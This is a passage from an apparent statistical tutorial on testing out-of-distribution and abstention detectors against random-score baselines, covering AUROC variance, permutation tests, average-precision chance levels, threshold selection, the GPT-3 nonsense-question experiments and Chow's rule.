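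The variance has to include this overlap. A single pair has a variance of 1/4. Two pairs that share an unrelated input are both correct when that input has the lowest of three scores, which happens with probability 1/3. Independent pairs would both be correct with probability 1/4, so the covariance is 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12. The same holds for pairs that share a related input. Each pair overlaps with m + n − 2 others, which gives

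variance = (1/4 + (m + n − 2)/12)/(mn) = (m + n + 1)/(12mn).

The standard deviation is the square root of this, or 0.058 for 50 inputs of each kind, so about 95% of random scores would have an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.61. The 0.56 that Liu and Paparrizos got from a random score would be only one standard deviation above chance on a test set of this size.

In the running example, with 300 unrelated and 700 related inputs, the standard deviation is 0.020. The size of the smaller group matters most. If only 20 of 1,000 inputs are unrelated, the standard deviation is 0.065, which is larger than it would be for 100 inputs divided evenly between the two groups.

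Results at a single threshold also vary by chance. When the example detector's scores are shuffled, an average of 93 of its 310 flagged inputs are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 6.7. The detector's actual count of 240 is about 22 standard deviations higher, so chance is not a plausible explanation. At a strict threshold with only 20 flags, the precision of a shuffled score has a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.02 at 310 flags. Precision-recall curves are therefore unsteady at the left end, where few inputs are flagged.

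Sampling error also helps in interpreting scores that do worse than random. *SECURE-AI* (Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a cough detector on 12,161 recordings and measured its uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random units switched off. The detector was right on 78.2% of all recordings but on only 60.4% of the half it was most certain about. A randomly chosen half would also average 78.2%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. The 17.8-point gap is far larger than chance would explain, so the score carries information, but the detector was less accurate when it was more certain.

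### The permutation test

A permutation test uses the shuffled-score control to measure chance variation directly, without a formula for the metric:

1. Compute the metric for the detector's real scores.
2. Shuffle the scores among the inputs, keep the labels where they are, and compute the metric again in exactly the same way.
3. Repeat the second step many times, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffled results that are at least as good as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,000.

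The p-value estimates how often an uninformative score would do at least as well as the detector. The added 1 is for the real arrangement, because it is one of the possible arrangements if the score is uninformative.

With very few inputs, one can list every arrangement. The earlier example had unrelated inputs with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and related inputs with scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Its AUROC was 7/9, or 0.78. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores belong to the unrelated inputs, and four of them give an AUROC of 7/9 or more. The p-value is 4/20, or 0.20, so an AUROC that would be respectable on a large test set is weak evidence here.

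For the AUROC, this procedure is the same as a standard statistical test, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also known as the Mann-Whitney test. It ranks all the inputs from lowest to highest score and adds up the ranks of the unrelated ones. In the example, these ranks are 1, 3 and 4, so the rank sum W is 8. The AUROC follows from it:

AUROC = 1 − (W − m(m + 1)/2)/(mn) = 1 − (8 − 6)/9 = 7/9.

W and the AUROC determine each other, so they give the same p-value. Statistical software can compute it without shuffling, either exactly or from the standard deviation above. When coarse scores produce ties, the calculation needs a correction, which shuffling makes automatically.

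Shuffling is more useful for metrics that have no such formula, but each repeat has to redo everything the evaluator did with the labels. If the evaluator chose the threshold with the best F1, each repeat must find the threshold with the best F1 for its own shuffled scores. If the detector learned from the same labelled inputs, each repeat must also retrain it on shuffled labels.

### Average precision in small test sets

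The usual chance level for average precision is the unrelated share u. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) derives it by treating the ranking as continuous.

Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured each time the system flags an unrelated input. Each value counts the input just flagged as correct, so in a finite test set a random ranking's expected average precision is higher than the share of unrelated inputs. With one unrelated and one related input, a random ranking has an average precision of either 1 or 1/2. The mean is 0.75, although the unrelated share is 0.50.

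*Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) shows that the expected average precision of a random ranking is above the share of positives, and gives a procedure for calculating it exactly. For each positive and each rank, the procedure multiplies the probability that the positive falls at that rank by the resulting precision. With two positives among five items, the share of positives is 0.40 but the expected average precision is 0.593, which Bestgen confirmed by listing all ten possible rankings.

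There is also a shorter derivation. Let N be the total number of inputs, and suppose an unrelated input is at rank i. Each of the i − 1 inputs ahead of it is unrelated with probability q = (m − 1)/(N − 1), so the expected precision at that point is

(1 + (i − 1)q)/i = q + (1 − q)/i.

In a random ranking, an unrelated input is equally likely to be at any rank. Averaging over all the ranks gives

expected average precision = q + (1 − q)H/N, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

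For the two inputs, q is 0 and H is 1.5, which gives 0.75 as it should. For 5 unrelated inputs among 100, q is 0.040 and H is 5.19, which gives 0.040 + 0.960 × 0.0519, or 0.090. A detector that scores 0.09 is therefore at chance, though comparing its score with the unrelated share of 0.05 would make it look almost twice as good as chance.

In *Average precision at cutoff k under random rankings*, Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026) prove a more general formula for average precision over the first k ranks and derive the variance. The table applies their formulas to three test sets, with k equal to N.

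| Unrelated | Related | Standard deviation of AUROC | Unrelated share | Expected average precision | Its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 700 | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.50 | 0.521 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.133 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.062 |

The correction hardly matters in the first row. Bestgen found that the correction was below 0.01 for every share tested when there were at least 600 items.

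In the last row, the standard deviation is a poor guide to what counts as unusual, because the distribution is lopsided. With 5 unrelated inputs in 100, average precision can't go below 0.030 but can go up to 1. One random ranking in 20 has an unrelated input in first place, which makes its average precision at least 0.228. So at least 5% of the time, a random score has an average precision more than four times the share of unrelated inputs.

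Cutting off a metric partway down the ranking changes its chance level. In one example from Manzhos and colleagues, half of 50 items are relevant and only the first 25 ranks count. A random ranking then averages about 0.284, far below the 0.50 one would expect from the share of relevant items.

### The chance distribution of the whole curve

Lopes and Bontempi (2014), in *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve*, derived the average precision-recall curve for a random ranking, along with the mean and variance of the area under the curve. According to their paper, researchers had previously used simulation to test whether an area was significantly better than random. Lopes and Bontempi instead fit a beta distribution to the mean and variance, which gives an approximate p-value without simulation. A beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and, unlike a bell curve,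 can be lopsided. Lopes (2015), in *Inference of gene networks from time series expression data*, applied the method to programs that infer which genes regulate one another.

In a small test set, the average random curve is not flat when precision is read at each new level of recall. For 5 unrelated inputs in 100, the expected precision is 0.16 when the first one is caught and 0.06 when the last one is. This happens because recall rises only when the system catches an unrelated input, which is also when precision jumps. The flat chance line derived earlier is still correct for a fixed number of flags.

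The chance level also depends on how the points on the curve are joined, so Lopes and Bontempi give results for different methods. In Gu and Hopkins's ten-input examples, random scores had average areas of about 0.64 and 0.91 for the two classifiers, whereas the formula for average precision, which uses steps, gives 0.69 and 0.92. The areas for a detector and its random control should therefore be computed with the same code.

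### What a random score gains from a sweep

Suppose a test set has n unrelated and n related inputs. At any threshold fixed in advance, a random score has an expected detection accuracy of 50%. If someone sweeps the threshold and reports the highest accuracy, the expected accuracy is above 50%.

Start with a threshold so low that the system flags nothing. It is then right about the n related inputs and wrong about the n unrelated ones. As the threshold rises, it passes the inputs one at a time. Each unrelated input adds one correct decision and each related input removes one. Recording these changes as steps of +1 and −1 produces a walk that starts at 0 and ends at 0, since there are n steps of each kind. If M is the highest point of the walk, then

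best accuracy = 1/2 + M/(2n).

With a random score, every order of the steps is equally likely. For n = 2 there are six orders:

| Order of steps | Highest point | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| + + − − | 2 | 100% |
| + − + − | 1 | 75% |
| + − − + | 1 | 75% |
| − + + − | 1 | 75% |
| − + − + | 0 | 50% |
| − − + + | 0 | 50% |

The average best accuracy is 70.8%, even though the score is random.

Listing the orders soon becomes impossible, but a standard argument about random walks, the reflection principle, replaces the list. Take any walk that reaches height r, and reverse every step after its first arrival there. The walk would have ended at 0, so it now ends at 2r, with n + r steps up and n − r steps down. Reversing the same steps again recovers the original walk, so each walk that reaches r has exactly one partner that ends at 2r. There are C(2n, n + r) such partners, where C(a, b) is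 the number of ways to choose b items from a. Dividing by the total number of walks gives

P(M ≥ r) = C(2n, n + r)/C(2n, n).

The mean of M is the sum of these probabilities for r from 1 to n. All the values of C(2n, j) add up to 4ⁿ, and they are symmetric around the middle one, so the values above the middle add up to (4ⁿ − C(2n, n))/2. The mean of M is therefore (4ⁿ/C(2n, n) − 1)/2, and

expected best accuracy = 1/2 + (4ⁿ/C(2n, n) − 1)/(4n).

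For n = 2 this gives 1/2 + (16/6 − 1)/8, or 70.8%, which matches the table. It gives 55.8% for n = 50 and 51.9% for n = 500. On larger test sets the gain is approximately 0.44/√n, so halving it takes four times as many inputs.

With 50 inputs of each kind, 14% of random scores reach an accuracy of 60% at their best threshold, but only about 4% reach it at a threshold fixed in advance to flag half of the inputs. A detector's best accuracy must be at least 63% for fewer than 5% of random scores to match it.

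The gain is smaller when the groups are unequal. In the running example, never abstaining already gives a detection accuracy of 70%. Most steps of the walk go down, so a random score's best threshold adds less than 0.1 percentage points on average. The baseline for a confidence score is therefore the 70% from never abstaining.

### The best of several random classifiers

People also choose the best of several systems, prompts or confidence scores. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) studies this for language models that classify examples after seeing a few solved ones in the prompt. Accuracy can depend heavily on which solved examples the prompt includes, so researchers often try many prompts and report the best. Yauney and Mimno argue that the best of t prompts should be required to beat the best of t random classifiers.

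Suppose there are N test examples, and let F(k) be the probability that one random classifier gets at most k of them right. The probability that all t classifiers get at most k right is F(k)ᵗ, so

expected best accuracy = (1/N) × the sum over k of k × (F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ).

For two classes and 100 examples, the best of ten random classifiers has an expected accuracy of 57.5%. With 1,000 examples, it takes more than 10,000 random classifiers for the expected best accuracy to be that high.

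This is more than the 55.8% from a sweep over 100 inputs, although the sweep tries 101 thresholds. Neighbouring thresholds flag almost the same inputs, so their results rise and fall together. By a rough calculation, the full sweep gains about as much as choosing the best of five independent random classifiers.

The same reasoning gives a p-value. A random classifier has a 0.028 probability of getting at least 60 of 100 two-class examples right. For the best of ten such classifiers, the probability is 1 − 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.25. An accuracy of 60% is therefore fairly good evidence that a prompt chosen in advance beats chance, but almost no evidence if the prompt was the best of ten.

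Yauney and Mimno tested six models with about 7 billion parameters each, compressed to 4-bit precision, on 16 multiple-choice tasks with at most 200 examples. They ran 288 experiments using one, two or four solved examples per prompt, and generally tried 200 prompts in each experiment. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 experiments but beat the best of the random classifiers in only 199. So 56 of the 255 apparent successes, or 22%, were no better than would be expected from repeated random guessing. Two tasks, formal fallacies and language identification, accounted for 24 of the 56.

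These models were weak, and Yauney and Mimno deliberately chose a hard setting. When they rechecked results from two earlier studies, between 3.3% and 9.8% of the apparent successes disappeared. The problem is smaller when models do well or when researchers try few prompts.

Yauney and Mimno also tested whether the stricter baseline predicts performance on new data. They randomly split each task into a validation set with 75% of the examples and a test set with the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The best of 200 prompts on the validation set beat ordinary chance on the test set 73% of the time.

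| Baseline the prompt had to beat in validation | Accuracy of the prediction | AUROC of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chance level | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Expected best of the random classifiers | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The ordinary baseline has the higher accuracy, mostly because it approves nearly everything. For a yes-or-no prediction, the AUROC is (1 + R − F)/2, where R and F are the shares of good and bad prompts approved. Together with the accuracies, this formula implies that the ordinary baseline approved almost every good prompt but also about two-thirds of the bad ones. The stricter baseline approved about 18% of the bad prompts, but it also rejected about 22% of the good ones.

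Yauney and Mimno also ranked the prompts by the share of random classifiers they outperformed. Both baselines produce the same ranking, with an AUROC of 0.90. They differ only in their threshold, so the choice between them depends on whether it is worse to pursue a bad prompt or to drop a good one.

The stricter baseline assumes that the random classifiers are independent. Two similar prompts usually make many of the same mistakes, so trying both is less likely to produce a high score by chance, and the baseline may be too strict. It also requires knowing the number of attempts. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023 on this kind of prompting, Yauney and Mimno found three that explicitly reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of times it had used the validation set.

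### Fixing the threshold on other data

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled inputs and measure performance on another. A threshold that gave a random score 55.8% on the first 100 inputs will give it 50% on average on the next 100, because the new scores didn't affect the choice. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) sweeps 99 thresholds on validation data, keeps the one with the highest balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes), and uses it unchanged in every later test.

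Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, did the same for models that should abstain on unanswerable questions about images. They selected a threshold for each of six confidence scores on data separate from the test set, then kept it fixed. On one benchmark, UNK-VQA, the model without a threshold answered 37.5% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 33.2% of the unanswerable ones. With a threshold on the maximum softmax probability, these figures became 32.1% and 42.4%. The harmonic mean of the two, which is the main metric, rose from 35.2% to 36.5%.

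The threshold was chosen on held-out data, so this gain does not come from picking a lucky threshold on the test set. But a random score would have produced it too. The threshold withheld 14% of the correct answers and 14% of the answers to unanswerable questions, and withholding 14% of all answers at random would give an expected harmonic mean of 36.7%. Four of the other five scores had harmonic means between 36.4% and 36.7%, and the best had 37.3%. Hasanov and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to more frequent refusal. Their own method, which changes the model's internal activations, reached 38.7%.

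The same softmax score did much better on questions whose correct answer was missing from the options. In that test, the threshold withheld 69% of the answers the model should not have given and 24% of the correct answers.

The data for choosing the threshold should also be separate from the data used to build the score. Solkhan and colleagues scored each recording by its distance from a reference group of correctly detected coughs. They report that a rejection threshold tuned on the validation half of their data had an F1 of 82% there and only 34% on the test half. A more likely explanation than a change in the kind of recording is that the reference group also came from the validation half, which would make that half's coughs look unusually close to it. The two halves came from the same collection and had about the same proportion of coughs. Solkhan and colleagues therefore use the AUROC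 as their main measure, and they warn that the operating points they picked from test data are only descriptive.

When a paper reports a sweep on test data, readers can use the counts to estimate how much of the gain is likely to be luck. *Semantic Flip* (2026) tests when a system should refuse questions about its physical surroundings. The preset threshold of 0.5 had an F1 of 0.738, and the best of five thresholds, 0.6, had 0.775. The reported rates fit a test set with 190 questions that should be refused and 190 that should be answered. With those counts, moving to 0.6 lost 12 correct refusals and avoided 41 mistaken ones. If only chance were involved, these 53 questions would split about evenly, with 26 or 27 on each side and a standard deviation of 3.6, so most of the improvement is probably real. The F1 at the preset threshold is still the safer estimate of performance on new questions.

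A threshold chosen on separate data still has sampling error. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds for a target abstention rate on a random half of the data and checked them on the other half. It repeated this 20 times per run, and the average error was below 1.2 percentage points in every setting. An abstention rate is easy to transfer to new data because it doesn't depend on labels. An error rate is harder to transfer because only the mistakes among the answered inputs provide information about it.

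One way to allow for chance variation is to leave a safety margin when choosing the threshold. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) uses 400 labelled items to find a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted items below 10%. It tests candidate thresholds in a fixed order. A threshold passes only if an exact binomial test rejects the hypothesis that its true error rate is above the target, and testing stops at the first failure. On the main group of test sets, the procedure found a passing threshold in 98% of random splits and kept 81% of the items on average. The error rate exceeded the target in 2.1% of the splits.

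A margin can greatly reduce the number of errors caught when the score is coarse. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) set thresholds for rejecting faulty mathematical proofs, using 100 valid proofs as calibration data. The threshold had to equal the second-highest calibration score to make it reasonably certain that no more than 5% of valid proofs would be rejected. One score was the number of votes, out of 16, to reject the proof. Its second-highest calibration value was 16, and the rule rejected only proofs that scored above the threshold, so it caught none of the 58 faulty proofs in the test. A score based on votes about specific errors caught 45 of them and rejected 2 of the 50 valid test proofs.

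## What beating a random score does not show

If a detector beats a random score, its score must be distributed differently over the related and unrelated inputs in the test set. This does not show that the score responds to an input's being unrelated, or that a system using the score will work well. People often draw these conclusions, but each needs its own evidence.

Suppose the 1,000 inputs of the running example are customer messages, and 240 of the 300 unrelated messages and 70 of the 700 related ones are short. A rule that flags every short message has a recall of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, the same as the running detector, and it beats a shuffled score just as easily. Message length carries information in this test set, but the rule ignores what the messages are about. If customers started to send long unrelated messages, the rule would flag none of them.

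A score can also respond to the right property but be too weak to help. When only 20 of 1,000 inputs were unrelated, the running detector made the system less accurate than one that answered everything, although it still beat random abstention.

### Nonsense questions and unusual ones

An informal test from 2022 shows how hard it can be to tell what a model is responding to. Douglas Hofstadter had published examples in *The Economist* of GPT-3, an early large language model, answering nonsensical questions as if they made sense. A user called rictic replied in the LessWrong post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* that the model could often distinguish nonsense from sensible questions if the prompt allowed for it. The prompt, which Willison reprinted in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, instructed GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about real events.

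Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He also saw a problem with the prompt, because "Yo be real" is a natural reply to a meaningful question if nobody could be expected to know the answer or the person asking is unlikely to care. He therefore added "I don't know" as a third option, for meaningful questions that the model couldn't answer, and gave one example of each kind of reply. He reported all 25 questions he ran with this prompt.

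| GPT-3's reply | Questions | Davis's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "Yo be real" | 4 | Three of the questions were meaningful |
| "I don't know" | 14 | Many of the questions were quite easy |
| An answer | 7 | Five right, two wrong |

GPT-3 replied "Yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. That reply was more reasonable when he asked for the name of the Prophet Amos's pet lobster. GPT-3 said it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. One of its two wrong answers predicted a solar eclipse in Buffalo on 7 April 2024, a day before the actual eclipse.

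Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to sort the three categories better than chance but was certainly not reliable, and he warned that the sample was very small. He also reran some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt. Those that had received "Yo be real" received it again, but those that had received "I don't know" now got wrong answers.

A model could beat chance even if Davis's suspicion is right, because nonsense questions are usually unusual, and a model that responds only to unusualness will pick them out from a list of everyday facts. Testing the suspicion requires questions that are unusual but meaningful, which Davis supplied. But his list contained very little nonsense, so it shows that GPT-3 raised false alarms but provides almost no evidence about its recall. If the lobster question was the only nonsensical one, four "Yo be real" replies placed at random would have hit it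 16% of the time.

In tests by readers of rictic's post, GPT-3 treated a question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents and a sum involving long decimals as nonsense. A commenter who had the software pick the best of 20 sampled replies got more sensible results, including several statements that no record existed, so some of the failures came from the sampling settings. The unusualness of the questions doesn't explain all the failures either, since in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* the model replied "yo be real" to the common question of how a computer hard drive works.

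Another commenter pointed out that the prompt makes the task easier because it includes a warning that some questions will be nonsense. The commenter guesses that this raises the model's initial probability of nonsense from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3. To raise that probability from 1 in 3 to 80%, the evidence in the question has to multiply the odds by 8, from 1:2 to 4:1. Starting from 1 in 10,000, it has to multiply them by about 40,000. A model can get a factor of 8 from what the commenter calls "cheap tricks", such as noticing that "prime number" and "Obama" appear in the same sentence. So a model can do well on a test with many nonsense questions by using a superficial cue that would be useless where nonsense is rare.

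GPT-3 is long obsolete, and a later comment on the same post reports that ChatGPT handled such questions without the special prompt. With newer models, it is still hard to separate a property from the others that usually occur with it.

### Uncertainty, distance and being unrelated

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a similar objection to most detectors of unrelated images. They argue that a classifier trained only on its known classes is not trained to learn what sets those classes apart from everything else. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs learns whatever features distinguish cats from dogs. If an airplane has some of those features, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog.

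Scores based on the classifier's output, such as the maximum softmax probability, measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose. Other scores use the network's internal features. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far an input's features are from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Li and colleagues say that using the first kind of score confuses uncertain inputs with unrelated ones, and using the second confuses distant inputs with unrelated ones.

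A related input can have an uncertain label. For example, many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, contain objects from several classes, so more than one label may be right. When Li and colleagues used the output-based scores to separate these photographs from images outside the 1,000 classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

A model can also give a confident answer to an unrelated input. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet and set thresholds that let 95% of the related images through. On average, more than 60% of the unrelated images got through too. A random score would have let 95% of them through, so these scores carry information, but a system using them would still answer most of the unrelated images.

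Distance-based scores fail when the network has not learned features that separate new inputs from its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

The language experiment is less convincing. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 92% of the examples from two other datasets, close to the 95% expected from a random score. But one of those datasets, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so answering its examples may be appropriate.

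Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies, including adding an extra class for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another remedy is to measure uncertainty about the model's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow and would disappear with unlimited data, although unrelated inputs would still exist.

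To estimate the best result that any feature-based score could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both related and unrelated images. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect on the hardest comparison. They call this shortfall irreducible, which may be too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better. But the existing detectors did worse than the linear classifier, so much of their error came from having no advance information about which features would matter.

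There is still a good practical case for these scores, because they work with an already trained classifier and leave its answers unchanged. Li and colleagues themselves describe the maximum softmax probability as highly competitive and say that training on many classes generally improves detection. According to earlier work cited in *VOLTA* (2026), softmax confidence does moderately well despite the criticism because of how deep networks arrange their decision boundaries and filter out unfamiliar features.

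The two positions are easier to reconcile than the title of Li and colleagues' paper suggests. They show that such a score isn't guaranteed to work on every kind of unrelated input, but it may still work on the kinds a particular system receives. A thermometer doesn't detect infections directly, but it is useful because many infections cause fever. A confidence score's usefulness also depends on a correlation. That correlation has to be measured separately for each kind of unrelated input, because an average over several kinds can hide a failure on one. *SABRE* (2026) questions whether a detector's success on a benchmark can be relied on in deployment at all.

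### Wrong answers that look like unrelated inputs

A confidence score may mainly reflect whether the classifier is about to make a mistake. Such a score is low both for unrelated inputs and for related inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested how well detectors tell these two groups apart.

The researchers trained 396 image classifiers, using three kinds of network and 22 sets of training labels. Most of the label sets contained errors, either made by human annotators or added deliberately by the researchers. They then tested 20 detectors on each classifier, using seven sets of unrelated images, including house numbers, satellite photographs and food.

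For each set of training labels, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report the best AUROC that each detector achieved with any of the classifiers. All 440 of these results are above 0.60, so by this measure every detector always beat a random score. But when they kept only the related images that the classifier got wrong, the maximum softmax probability had a median AUROC of about 0.5 for separating them from unrelated images. Only four of the 20 detectors, all of which use the network's internal features, had a median of at least 0.6, and none of the others had a median above 0.55.

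A detector can pass the usual test and fail this one because the AUROC is an average over pairs. If the classifier gets a share s of the related inputs right, then

AUROC = s × AUROC(right) + (1 − s) × AUROC(wrong),

where the two terms compare unrelated inputs with the related inputs classified rightly and wrongly. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.95 for the first comparison and 0.50 for the second. The overall AUROC is 0.93 if the classifier is 95% accurate, 0.86 if it is 80% accurate, and 0.73 if it is 50% accurate. On an easy dataset with few mistakes, the usual AUROC hardly reveals the problem. This also explains why detection with the maximum softmax probability seemed to improve as classifiers became more accurate. A better classifier simply leaves fewer mistakes for the score to confuse with unrelated inputs.

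The detector from the running example does better. It flags 80% of the unrelated inputs, 30% of the related inputs that the classifier gets wrong and 5% of those it gets right. Treated as two-valued scores, its flags have an AUROC of 0.875 for separating unrelated inputs from related ones the classifier gets right, and 0.75 for separating them from related ones it gets wrong. With 80% accuracy on the related inputs, the formula gives the overall AUROC of 0.85 found earlier.

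Label errors made the classifiers in this study less accurate than usual, but they don't fully explain the result. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also used networks pre-trained on ImageNet to recognise bird species and aircraft models, holding out some species and models as unrelated inputs. The detectors again did poorly at separating misclassified images from unrelated ones.

How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged input. If the system only withholds its answer, flagging a likely mistake is a benefit. If it tells the user that the question is off topic, or collects flagged inputs as candidates for a new class, flagging a likely mistake does harm. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ask whether detectors should let misclassified inputs through. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that the usual evaluation doesn't depend on the classifier that the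 detector monitors. In the running example, a perfect detector of unrelated inputs would flag all 300 of them and let through all 700 related ones. The system would still answer 140 of those 700, or one in five, wrongly.

### Stronger controls

A random score is the weakest of several possible controls. The others show more specifically where a detector's result comes from.

| Control | What a detector shows by beating it |
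|---|---|
| The best rule that ignores the input | Flagging everything, nothing or a random share would not do as well |
| A single surface feature | The score does better than length, brightness or another simple property |
| An untrained network | Training contributed to the result |
| Maximum softmax probability | The score improves on the confidence that the classifier already provides |

Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *The Dutch Draw*, calculate the control in the first row. Their rule flags a random subset of a fixed size, and they choose the size that gives the best expected result on the metric in use. In the running example, a subset of k inputs contains 0.3k unrelated ones on average. F1 is twice the number of right flags divided by the sum of all flags and all unrelated inputs, so

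expected F1 = 2 × 0.3k/(k + 300) = 0.6k/(k + 300).

At k = 310, the number of inputs that the detector flags, the random score's expected F1 is 0.305. It rises with k, because k/(k + 300) does, and reaches the maximum of 0.46 mentioned earlier when the rule flags every input. The detector's F1 of 0.79 is well above both values, but a detector with an F1 of 0.40 would beat the random score at the same abstention rate and still score below a rule that always abstains.

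The best rule depends on the metric. Never abstaining gives the highest detection accuracy, 0.70 here. Flagging everything gives a recall of 1, so no detector can beat the baseline on recall alone. Every rule of this kind has a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

Van de Bijl and colleagues call it "a major warning sign" if a model fails to beat their baseline. In their heart disease example, always predicting disease gave an F1 of 0.735. A decision tree got 0.727 and a nearest-neighbour method 0.710, so they advise against using either. But both models had an accuracy of 0.710 against a baseline of 0.581, and a balanced accuracy above 0.71 against 0.50. The reported proportions are consistent with a test set of only 31 patients, 18 of them ill, so none of these figures is precise. Still, an informative model can have a lower F1 than a rule that ignores the data. Comparing a model's F1 with the baseline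 tests whether its decisions are worth using, provided F1 reflects what the user cares about.

They also suggest rescaling a metric so that the baseline is 0 and a perfect result is 1. The F1 of the detector in the running example would then be (0.787 − 0.462)/(1 − 0.462), or 0.60. They caution that nobody yet knows how much information it takes to score a given amount above the baseline.

One way to test a surface feature is to use it as the score and compute the same metrics. In the customer messages, flagging the short ones did exactly as well as the running detector. But a detector could also beat message length by combining it with another superficial cue, so a stricter test compares only messages of similar length. The length rule flags all 240 unrelated and all 70 related messages in the short group, and none of the 60 unrelated or 630 related messages in the long group. Recall equals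 the false alarm rate in both groups, so the rule is no better than chance once length is held constant. A detector that responds to the topic should still do better than chance in each group.

Comparing scores within length groups takes more data, because the standard deviation of a random score's AUROC is about 0.039 within each group, compared with 0.020 for the whole test set. The comparison also rules out only the features that someone thought to check. Davis used unusual but meaningful questions to apply the same idea to a property that is harder to measure than length.

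Comparison with an untrained network reveals a different mistake, that of attributing a result to training when it comes from the size of the raw readings, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

The maximum softmax probability is often the hardest of these controls to beat. In the study by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, its best AUROC with clean CIFAR-10 labels was 91.3%, and ten of the other 19 detectors scored lower, though some only slightly. On clothing photographs with clean labels, it reached only 77.6%, while the best detector reached 95.4%. So a new detector that beats it on one dataset has not necessarily beaten a strong competitor.

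The controls aren't strictly ordered by difficulty. Brightness may beat the maximum softmax probability on a badly assembled test set, so a detector could pass the last test in the table and fail an earlier one.

### Whether random baselines are too easy

Van de Bijl and colleagues argue that beating a simple dummy classifier may be too easy to be informative. They compare a baseline to a high-jump bar, which can't separate good athletes from poor ones if anyone can clear it. A random score is often too easy a baseline for modern detectors. All 20 detectors in the study by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues beat it, but most of them could barely distinguish a mistake from an unrelated input.

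The usual defense of a random score is that it tests the evaluation as well as the detector, because we know in advance what result it should get. The clearest example is the inflated F1 values under point adjustment. A stronger baseline would have been less useful there, since nobody knows beforehand what a good detector should score, and a high F1 would have looked like success.

Comparing an AUROC with the chance level of 0.5 can also expose mistakes in the labels. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that had placed one of the classifier's training classes among the unrelated inputs. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. An AUROC far below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the labels, although it doesn't always mean they are wrong.

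A random score would have had an AUROC of about 0.5 on the faulty benchmark, both before and after the correction, so it would not have revealed the fault. Because it ignores the inputs, it can't reveal that an input is in the wrong group or that all the unrelated images are darker than the related ones. It can reveal that a metric gives credit to scores that carry no information. The objection is therefore right that beating a random score shows little about a detector, but that is a poor reason to leave the random score out. Running one takes almost no effort, and the stronger controls are hard to interpret if the metric itself is faulty.

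## Choosing the threshold at which to abstain

A threshold sweep gives the error rates at every possible threshold, but a system has to run at one of them. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The sweep doesn't measure this, so whoever runs the system has to supply that information.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs w and abstaining costs c. If the classifier's answer has probability p of being right, answering costs (1 − p)w on average, while abstaining costs c in every case. Answering is cheaper when (1 − p)w < c, which is the same as

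p > 1 − c/w.

Under Chow's rule, if a wrong answer is penalized twice as heavily as abstaining, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer is penalized five times as heavily, the probability of being right has to exceed 0.8. If abstaining is penalized at least as heavily as a wrong answer, the system should never abstain.

Chow's rule calculates a probability threshold from the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions, so it works only if the score is a *calibrated* probability, meaning that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. If a wrong answer is penalized twice as heavily as an abstention, Chow's threshold is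 0.5 and the system answers everything, whereas a threshold of 0.85 would make it abstain every time it is wrong and only when it is wrong.

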